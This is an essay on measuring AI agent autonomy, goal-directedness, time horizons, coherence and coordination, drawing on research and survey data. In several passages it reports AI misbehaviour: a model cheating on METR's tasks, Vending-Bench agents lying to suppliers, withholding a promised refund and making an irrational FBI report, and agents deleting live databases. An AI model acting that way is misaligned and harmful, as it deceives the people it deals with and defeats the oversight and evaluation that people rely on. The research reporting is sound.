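A biologist gives AlphaFold a protein's sequence of amino acids, and it returns a predicted shape. It does only this task, and people do everything before and after, so its generality and autonomy are both 1. Its efficacy is 2 because its predictions affect the world only through the people who use them. It calculates an answer without choosing steps towards a goal, so its goal complexity is 0, and by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's standard it isn't an agent.

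ChatGPT-3.5 wrote its replies on its own, but people had to start each task and check the result. It could influence what people did but couldn't act online. It handled complicated requests in many fields, though it was bad at breaking the hardest ones into parts.

The coding agent can make a long series of lasting changes without help. Fixing a bug may require it to reproduce the error, find the cause, change the code without breaking anything else and test the result, in the right order. It is no more general than the chatbot, so a measure of breadth would not distinguish them.

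Adding up the four ratings doesn't give a useful total, because there is no reason to treat a level of autonomy as equal to a level of generality. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings add up to 14 for a Waymo driverless car and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.

### Where definitions of "agent" conflict

The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026) organises earlier research around five criteria: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. Interaction, autonomy and goal-directed behaviour largely match Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions. But the compendium makes learning a separate criterion and treats generality as just one component of it.

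Companies also define agents differently. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires that language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Suppose a program handles refunds by following six fixed steps and uses a language model only to read the customer's email. It meets OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, because the model doesn't choose the steps. A much older textbook definition, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote, covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, so it would include a thermostat.

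*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) sets minimum requirements instead of choosing a definition. To be included, a system must do most tasks independently, make at least three tool calls in a row without help, be able to change files on a computer, and adapt to new tasks. It must also be publicly available and prominent. Of the 95 candidates, 30 qualified.

A different problem with many of the measures in the compendium is that they mix agency with skill. On one navigation score, for example, an agent gets half marks if it takes a 20-metre route to its destination when a 10-metre route was available. The agent may have been careless or just bad at finding its way.

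### An experiment on goal-directedness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

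In one task, a model was given three, four or five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%, so it needed several readings for a good estimate. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model to estimate just one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. The simulation gave the best result the model's abilities allow.

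For example, a tower of two random blocks is 15 cm tall on average. If the simulated builder's towers average 17 cm and the model's real towers average 16.5 cm, the model scores (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.75.

In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, build them despite interference from random errors and passages from Wikipedia, or do all of this without knowing the heights. The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all available by early 2025.

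Most models fell short of a full score on tasks that involved measuring, though the shortfalls of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough that they could be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. For instance, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

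The scores differed from ordinary performance. No model built towers perfectly when there was interference, but two scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building when that was its only task, but no better than the others when it also had to plan, so its score was lower. The models ranked roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. But all the tasks involved blocks, and the models are now old. A low score may also reflect training to finish quickly, which conflicts with careful measurement.

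Something that only looks like a goal can also distract a model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a small OpenAI model find its way across a grid. When it needed a key to open a door, it reached its destination every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They warn that behaviour alone can't establish what a system is pursuing, since a system might behave well in a test because doing so served a different goal.

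### One model, several ratings

A system's agency depends on the model and on what people let it do. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, separates three influences. The model and its memory determine how complex a goal the system can pursue, its tools determine which actions it can take, and its configuration determines how often it must stop for a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats autonomy as a harness setting that developers can adjust for each task and tool.

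The same model can therefore receive different ratings depending on how it is deployed. In a chat window with no tools, it might rate 2 for both autonomy and efficacy. If a company lets it work on live software and handle ordinary cases without approval, its autonomy rises to 4 and its efficacy to 3. If it instead works on a disposable copy of the software, with a person ready to take over, both ratings fall to 2.

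One way to rate the whole system is to read its code. Stein, Cihon and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score the software that runs an agent for impact and oversight. This is cheaper and safer than running the agent, but evaluators can't tell from the code how carefully people check the agent's work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if human approval is a formality, an agent's real autonomy is higher than the policy states. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal.

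### Autonomy in actual use

The best data on permitted autonomy come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one stretch of work in a thousand rose from almost 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause.

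Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The five-hour figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model runs. Few employers would leave a worker unsupervised on tasks the worker fails half the time, so some of the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they get may be sensible caution. Anthropic also sells these agents, so it benefits if customers trust them more.

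People gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. Across about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

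A change of settings can make an AI more autonomous without any change to the model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August an automated check would replace most permission requests on several subscription plans. Users had been approving 97% of those requests, though they rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. This suggests many approvals were a formality, but most of the requests were probably also harmless.

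Agents have also gained more power to act. Stein examined 177,000 publicly available agent tools and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. About 90% of downloads were of tools for software work.

Other industries are more cautious. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports a survey in which every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look things up but not act. By contrast, EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reports that 41% of senior leaders said their organisations let agents make or approve important business decisions. Only 6% had full monitoring and recovery controls for most or all of their agents. The surveys had different respondents and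 questions, but they suggest that organisations differ greatly in what they let agents do, even though they can all buy the same models.

### Agency and impact

AlphaFold shows that a system with almost no agency can have a large effect. It has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its creators shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists supplied the agency by deciding which proteins mattered, designing experiments and acting on the results.

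But the number of biologists limits how much use anyone can make of those predictions. An agent that could choose questions and run experiments would do the work of additional researchers as well as help existing ones. The argument for very fast growth depends on this difference between tools and workers. Systems with low agency could still revolutionise one field, but an economy that runs without human labour would need systems with high agency.

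An AI with high agency achieves little without skill. Lassiter and Bent's compendium includes a "loop rate", the share of an agent's steps that repeat earlier ones. An unsupervised agent that spends 100 steps switching between two web pages has complete autonomy, but its loop rate is 98% and it gets nothing done.

### Risk and supervision

Agency predicts some harms that breadth doesn't, because even an unskilled agent can do damage. If a chatbot suggests a command that would erase a customer database, nothing happens unless a person runs it. An agent with access to the database can run the command itself. Stein cites real cases in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

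Each of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions affects supervision differently. A system with little autonomy may need only occasional review, while a highly autonomous one may need constant monitoring and a way to stop it. Efficacy indicates how much harm a mistake could do. Goal complexity affects how easily people can tell whether the system did what they wanted, since checking a summary against a document is much easier than judging a long-term business strategy. A regulator can use generality to help decide whether rules for one industry are enough.

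*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people can't approve every action when agents carry out long series of them. It recommends requiring approval based on how risky and reversible an action is, and relaxing the requirement as an agent proves reliable. Anthropic's data show that among customers who build their own agents on its models, the share of actions with some human involvement already falls from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex ones, where mistakes are often hardest to spot. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible.

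## Can AI be rated by how long and how consistently it pursues a goal?

The length of task an AI system can complete is a better guide to whether it could take over someone's work than the number of tasks it can attempt. By the best-known measure, that length has grown about twentyfold since early 2025. But most measurements come from tidy software tasks, and similar systems manage much less on real work.

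Coherence has two senses. One is staying on course through a long task, and the other is behaving consistently when the same task or choice comes up again. A system can have either without the other. An agent might finish a month-long project but do it differently every time, while a spam filter treats the same email the same way every time but never has to follow a plan. (Fourati uses "coherence" for something else, a balance among a system's abilities.)

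### Experts with a time limit

Richard Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, proposed replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an AGI with a scale. A *t-AGI* is a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. The limit applies only to the people, so the machine can take as long as it likes. Some of his examples are:

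| Time the experts get | Tasks on which the AI must beat them |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia, recognising objects |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, diagnosing patients, writing short articles |
| 1 day | Negotiating business deals, developing apps, reviewing scientific papers |
| 1 month | Founding a start-up, writing an operating system, making scientific discoveries |
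| 1 year | Almost everything |

The scale stops at a year because Ngo thinks people can almost always divide longer projects into parts that don't require understanding the whole. In 2023 he judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs.

He gave several reasons why long tasks should be harder for AI. People also find it difficult to stay on course, even though evolution presumably selected strongly for the ability to do so. The longer a language model works, the less its situation resembles anything in its training data. Training on long tasks is also slow and expensive. An agent could make 720 one-hour attempts in the time it takes to make one month-long attempt, so developers get far less data from the long task.

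One reader objected that the kind of work people do in a month matters more than how long it takes. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a person about a month, but the reader expected AI to manage it soon. Spending a month designing a new kind of laser sensor is different, the reader argued, because the engineer has to develop concepts that nobody has written down. Ngo replied that it would be much longer before AI could match a summary that an expert had spent a month on, because a good summary also depends on exploring the book's ideas. He conceded that month-long tasks won't all become possible for AI at once, but he expected the gaps between them to be shorter than one would otherwise think.

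Calculating a single *t* for current models requires choosing a list of "most cognitive tasks". Measures of generality have the same problem.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, the evaluator that ran the trial with open-source developers, made the idea measurable by limiting it mainly to software. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and a statistical review by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method:

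1. METR collects self-contained tasks, each with a program that scores the result. The version it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Skilled professionals do each task against the clock, usually with about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks there were too few valid attempts, so METR used an expert's figure instead.
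3. The AI agent attempts each task about six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people need.
5. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve has this form:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

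METR estimated that GPT-5 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks 2 hours 17 minutes long, but 80% of the time only on tasks 25 minutes long, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. On a task of about four and a half hours, GPT-5 would succeed 36% of the time.

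The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at around 30 seconds, which shows how much the choice of success rate matters. That figure is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

### From minutes to a working week

The original 2025 paper found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models then available, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised estimates, estimates that by early 2026 the longest horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

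The estimates also became much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

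Cheating makes the result even less certain. In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its horizon depended almost entirely on how they scored the runs in which it cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure | About 11 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

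METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks and published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier ones. Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours in the 17 months between o3 and Astra takes about four and a half doublings, or one every 3.8 months.

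The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. If the human times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would also be twice as long, and the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used better professionals for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

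Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take them two. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Why small errors matter on long tasks

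Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to finish a task, each step has a 99% chance of being right, and any mistake ruins the result. The agent succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If each step is 99.9% reliable, the agent succeeds about 90% of the time.

In this model, an agent that is 99% reliable per step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, while one that is 99.9% reliable has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task. The horizon can therefore grow tenfold through an improvement that a user who asks for one step at a time would barely notice.

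Fixing a mistake helps as much as avoiding it. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right fixes half its errors, only 0.5% of steps ruin the task, and it completes 100 steps 61% of the time. If it fixes nine errors in ten, its success rate rises to 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many. Kwa and colleagues credit the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

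An agent can repair only the mistakes it notices and can undo. It can rerun a failed test, but it can't unsend an email to a customer. If it misunderstands the request at the start, it may not notice, because every later step may look correct.

METR's results also show that random slips cause only some of the failures. If they caused all of them, GPT-5's 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon, but it was more than five times as long. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It seems to have lacked some ability needed for the tasks it always failed.

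Retrying helps less when an AI consistently fails at some tasks. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts give at least one success 88% of the time. But if the AI always succeeds at a third of tasks, always fails at another third and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest, three attempts raise its success rate only from 50% to 63%. Someone also has to recognise which attempt worked.

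### Running a vending machine for a year

Vending-Bench, a long simulation that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in 2025, shows how an agent goes off course. The agent runs a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. To make money, it has to find suppliers, order stock by email, fill the machine and set prices. Each of these jobs is easy, so the test is whether the agent can keep doing them for months.

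Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average result, about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Models misread delivery dates, forgot orders, or got stuck on something irrelevant, and rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to restock products that had not arrived, decided to close the business, and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's memory filling up, so a larger memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

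Andon Labs released a harder version in November 2025 that simulates a full year. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 at launch, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, so the best agents stayed in business but earned far less than they could have.

Greater coherence didn't make the agents behave better. Told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund that it never sent, and lied to suppliers to get lower prices. An agent that pursues profit all year can do more damage than one that forgets its orders, because it can keep cheating people the whole time.

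### Tidy tasks and real work

A model with a long horizon on METR's tasks may still be unable to do a week of someone's job. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, so an experienced employee might do a "40-hour" task much faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and an automatic score, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't check. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their success rates fell substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of using automatic scoring.

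Companies' records of their own work suggest that AI models have much shorter horizons on that work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success on research work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models based on METR's tasks. The METR-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

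The comparison has weaknesses. METR had not measured all of these models, so Naam estimated their horizons from a general index of AI capabilities. Some of the companies' tasks may also be impossible. If more than a fifth are, even a perfect agent could not reach 80% success.

The gap looks smaller at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which reports on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, still far short of a working week. Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the process of running a trained model.

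Models show a similar weakness on METR's new open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a program can check the answer. It is much harder when success is vague or takes a year to become clear, as with choosing a new line of research.

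Developers' training priorities can also inflate the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of the suite had only 14 tasks in the range that decided the best models' scores. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning tasks, which AI companies already train their models to do. Solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also estimates horizons outside software, in fields such as self-driving and computer use, though often with less reliable data. Horizons grew exponentially in these fields too, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. With a hundredfold difference, a model with a 40-hour horizon in one field would have a 24-minute horizon in another.

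So far, the software horizon has not predicted economic change much better than breadth has. It was several hours long by the end of 2025, but AI's effect on American productivity was still tiny in mid-2026. A fairer test would be whether output rises first in industries where agents can complete long tasks reliably. That would require measuring horizons on each industry's own work, preferably at a success rate of 80% or higher.

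### Systematic and random errors

Consistency across attempts matters because an AI that fails in the same way every time poses a different problem from one that fails unpredictably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10 and three models each answer twice:

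| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 6 and 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 10 and 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column *error-incoherence*. They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tests included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about safety. They adapted the formula for multiple-choice answers and for code.

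The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although their accuracy was about the same. This doesn't prove that length causes incoherence, since an attempt may run longer because it is already incoherent.

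Larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, the share of errors that were random fell with model size. On the hardest questions, it stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. Giving models more room to reason, or combining several answers, made errors less random.

The random share of error can rise even as a model's behaviour becomes more consistent. Suppose an old model has a total error of 16, of which 4 is variance, and a new one has a total error of 4, of which 3 is variance. The new model's answers vary less, but the random share rises from 25% to 75% because systematic error has fallen much more.

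The research tests a theory that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, proposed in 2023. He suggested that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes harder to describe as the pursuit of a single goal. In a survey, he asked one group to rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another to rank them by coherence. The entities that the first group considered more intelligent tended to seem less coherent to the second. But people know far more about a famous person's contradictions than about an ant's, so the coherence ranking may partly reflect how much they knew about each entity.

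Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of very capable AI on long tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, an operator could catch many failures by running an agent several times and comparing the results, at least before it does anything irreversible. Comparing runs wouldn't reveal systematic errors, because they would appear in every run. The experiments used models from 2025 and tasks with known targets, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for a week. Systematic failures still happen, as with the vending agent, whose lies served the goal in its instructions.

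### Consistent preferences

Coherence can also mean that a system's choices are consistent with one another. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by asking language models which outcome they preferred in many pairs drawn from a list of 500. They asked each question several times and in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then used some of the choices to give each outcome a score, and checked how well the scores predicted the rest.

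An inconsistent chooser might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can fit such a cycle. In the largest models, the chance of finding a cycle was below 1%. Larger models also chose more decisively, and scores predicted their choices better. Despite the apparent conflict with Sohl-Dickstein's theory, the two lines of research measure different things. A model can give stable answers to one-sentence questions and still act incoherently in a long task.

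The method may also make preferences look more definite than they are, because the models had to choose even when they might have been indifferent. The answers are also only what a model writes when asked. To find out whether the preferences guide its actions, researchers would have to give an agent a long task with chances to trade one outcome for another, and see whether it made the same choices on the last day as on the first.

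## Does the effect depend on how well many agents work together?

It probably does to some extent, but nobody has shown that poor coordination is the main reason AI's economic effect has been small. In several experiments, groups of AI agents wasted effort or spread one another's mistakes. But in 2026 groups of agents completed some very large mathematical projects, with computers checking the proofs.

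The argument for measuring coordination is that most paid work happens in firms. An AI that beats any single accountant still has to compete with accounting firms, whose members divide the work and make up for one another's weaknesses. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), by three researchers at Google DeepMind, turns this argument into a mathematical model. Imas calls the solo AI agent "the wrong economic object" in a note about the research.

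### Competence and coordination

The model separates two kinds of ability. *Competence* is skill at particular kinds of work, such as coding or writing, and determines how much each worker produces in a firm of a given size. *Coordination* is the ability to work well with others and determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows.

The main example is an economy of 14 people:

| Role | Number | Coding | Writing | Coordination |
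|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding skill and its average writing skill, so a serious weakness in either keeps its competence low. A coder with a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, when working alone, as does a writer with the reverse skills. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5. That is almost three times the competence of any member, though no member's skills have improved. Imas and colleagues call this *mosaic intelligence*.

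Output also depends on the size of the firm:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m ÷ (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

Here L is the firm's competence, m is the number of workers and c is their average coordination. The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The third is the net cost of dealing with more colleagues, through meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims. As long as c is below 1, this cost eventually outweighs the gain, and output per worker is highest when the firm has this many members:

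best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

When coordination (c) is 0.75, the best team size is six. A balanced team of six makes 13.8 units per person, and merging two such teams would lower that to 13.2. The best size rises to about 17 when c is 0.9 and 174 when it is 0.99. When c is 1 or above, there is no best size, because a bigger team always produces more per person. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. In this model, it doesn't because human coordination stays below 1.

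The formula for the best firm size doesn't include workers' competence, so doubling every worker's competence doubles output but doesn't change the best size.

The coordinators show why tests of individuals can mislead. They are the worst workers in the economy at both tasks and would earn only 0.70 working alone. In a team with six specialists, a coordinator raises the average coordination to 0.78 and the best team size to seven, and earns 2.41.

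### Four kinds of AI

AI enters the example as a model that any firm can copy, at a cost of 1 per copy. People who don't work in a firm have an alternative worth 0.25. There are two markets: a huge one that will buy almost any amount, and a small niche market. Imas and colleagues then compare four kinds of AI:

| AI | Best size of an AI-only firm | Human employment | Human pay |
|---|---|---|---|
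| None | – | All 14 work | Specialists 4.15, coordinators 2.41 |
| **Minimal AGI:** matches the average person working alone | About 7 copies | All 14 work | Specialists 2.90, coordinators 1.30 |
| **Supercompetent:** beats everyone at both tasks, but coordinates no better than minimal AGI | About 7 copies | All 14 work, but the specialists move to the niche market | Specialists 0.39, coordinators 0.48 |
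| **Supercooperative:** coordination above 1, but modest skills | No limit | Specialists work, some coordinators don't | Coordinators 0.25 |
| **Superintelligence:** beats everyone at everything, with coordination above 1 | No limit | Specialists work in the niche market, coordinators don't work | Coordinators 0.25 |

Minimal AGI doesn't put anyone out of work, because a firm of seven copies makes only about 4.9 units per copy, far less than the human teams make per person. But companies can add as many copies as they like, which lowers the price of the product from 0.30 to about 0.20, the cost of making it with AI. As a result, the specialists' pay falls by 30%.

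Supercompetent AI makes specialist skills cheap but still needs help with coordination, so coordinators earn more than specialists. Once AI is supercooperative, coordinators lose that advantage too. A single giant AI firm takes over the large market because it can undercut any smaller firm. Specialists keep some work even under superintelligence because their pay falls far enough to compete with the cost of computing, though Imas and colleagues consider only AI that has just become superintelligent.

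Jobs can also disappear suddenly. In another version of the example, people won't work for less than 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy, and the AI has a skill of 4 at both tasks. When its coordination is 0.80, AI firms make 12.2 units per copy, less than the human teams' 13.8, and all twelve specialists have jobs. At about 0.85, AI firms match the human teams, the human firms close, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. When people and AI work in the same firm, the firm replaces the people gradually.

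Imas and colleagues conclude that an improvement in coordination too small to show up on any benchmark could reorganise an economy. That is true in the example, but a small improvement in skill could do the same. With coordination still at 0.80, raising the AI's skill from 4 to about 4.5 would make AI firms just as cheap.

### Does the model explain the small effect?

In the model, rapid AI progress has changed the economy so little for two reasons. First, AI competes with teams of people who have different strengths, while copies of one AI system all have the same weaknesses, so adding copies increases capacity but not breadth. Second, AI coordinates poorly, so firms made up only of AI stay too small to replace human ones.

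The first reason depends on how uneven people's skills are. *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, describes a test of this from a companion essay, *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026). A hundred people took tests in six fields, including mathematics, science and culture, and a person's score in one field barely predicted their score in another. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. In the model economy, pairing each coder with a writer beats pairing the twelve specialists at random by about 41%, which isn't wildly higher than the gain in the test. But the weak correlation between fields conflicts with the long-standing evidence for *g*, and a hundred people are too few to overturn that evidence.

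The model fits flat employment much better than flat output. With the demand equation in the example, minimal AGI would lower prices so much that a market 100 times the size of the niche one would buy about 6,500 units. The 14 people can make only about 182, so AI firms would make nearly all the rest. Output has not risen anything like this much, so either current AI falls short of the example's minimal AGI, or something the model leaves out, such as the time firms need to reorganise, is limiting output.

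Pay hasn't followed the predicted pattern either. Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment, but in the studies he and his colleagues cite, junior employment in exposed occupations fell by 7.7% to 19%, and starting wages fell by only 4.2%. These figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough. In the example, minimal AGI cuts the coordinators' pay by 46%, more than it cuts the specialists', whereas the pay of real senior staff has been stable or rising.

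### How badly do agents coordinate?

The claim that AI coordinates poorly rests partly on a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, who collected more than 1,600 records of groups of AI agents working in seven software frameworks. Imas and colleagues report that these groups failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into 14 types in three categories: badly designed systems, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy", because even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is flawed.

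A high failure rate doesn't prove that coordination was the problem, since one agent working alone might have failed at the same tasks. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared single agents with groups. They tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, keeping the tools, instructions and computing power the same. The groups had a central coordinator, direct communication between agents, both, or neither.

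Kim and colleagues found that adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Uncoordinated groups made early errors up to 17.2 times worse. But they conclude more generally that results depend on whether how the agents are organised suits the task. Similarly, *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) notes that groups can beat single agents on tasks that involve exploring many possibilities at once.

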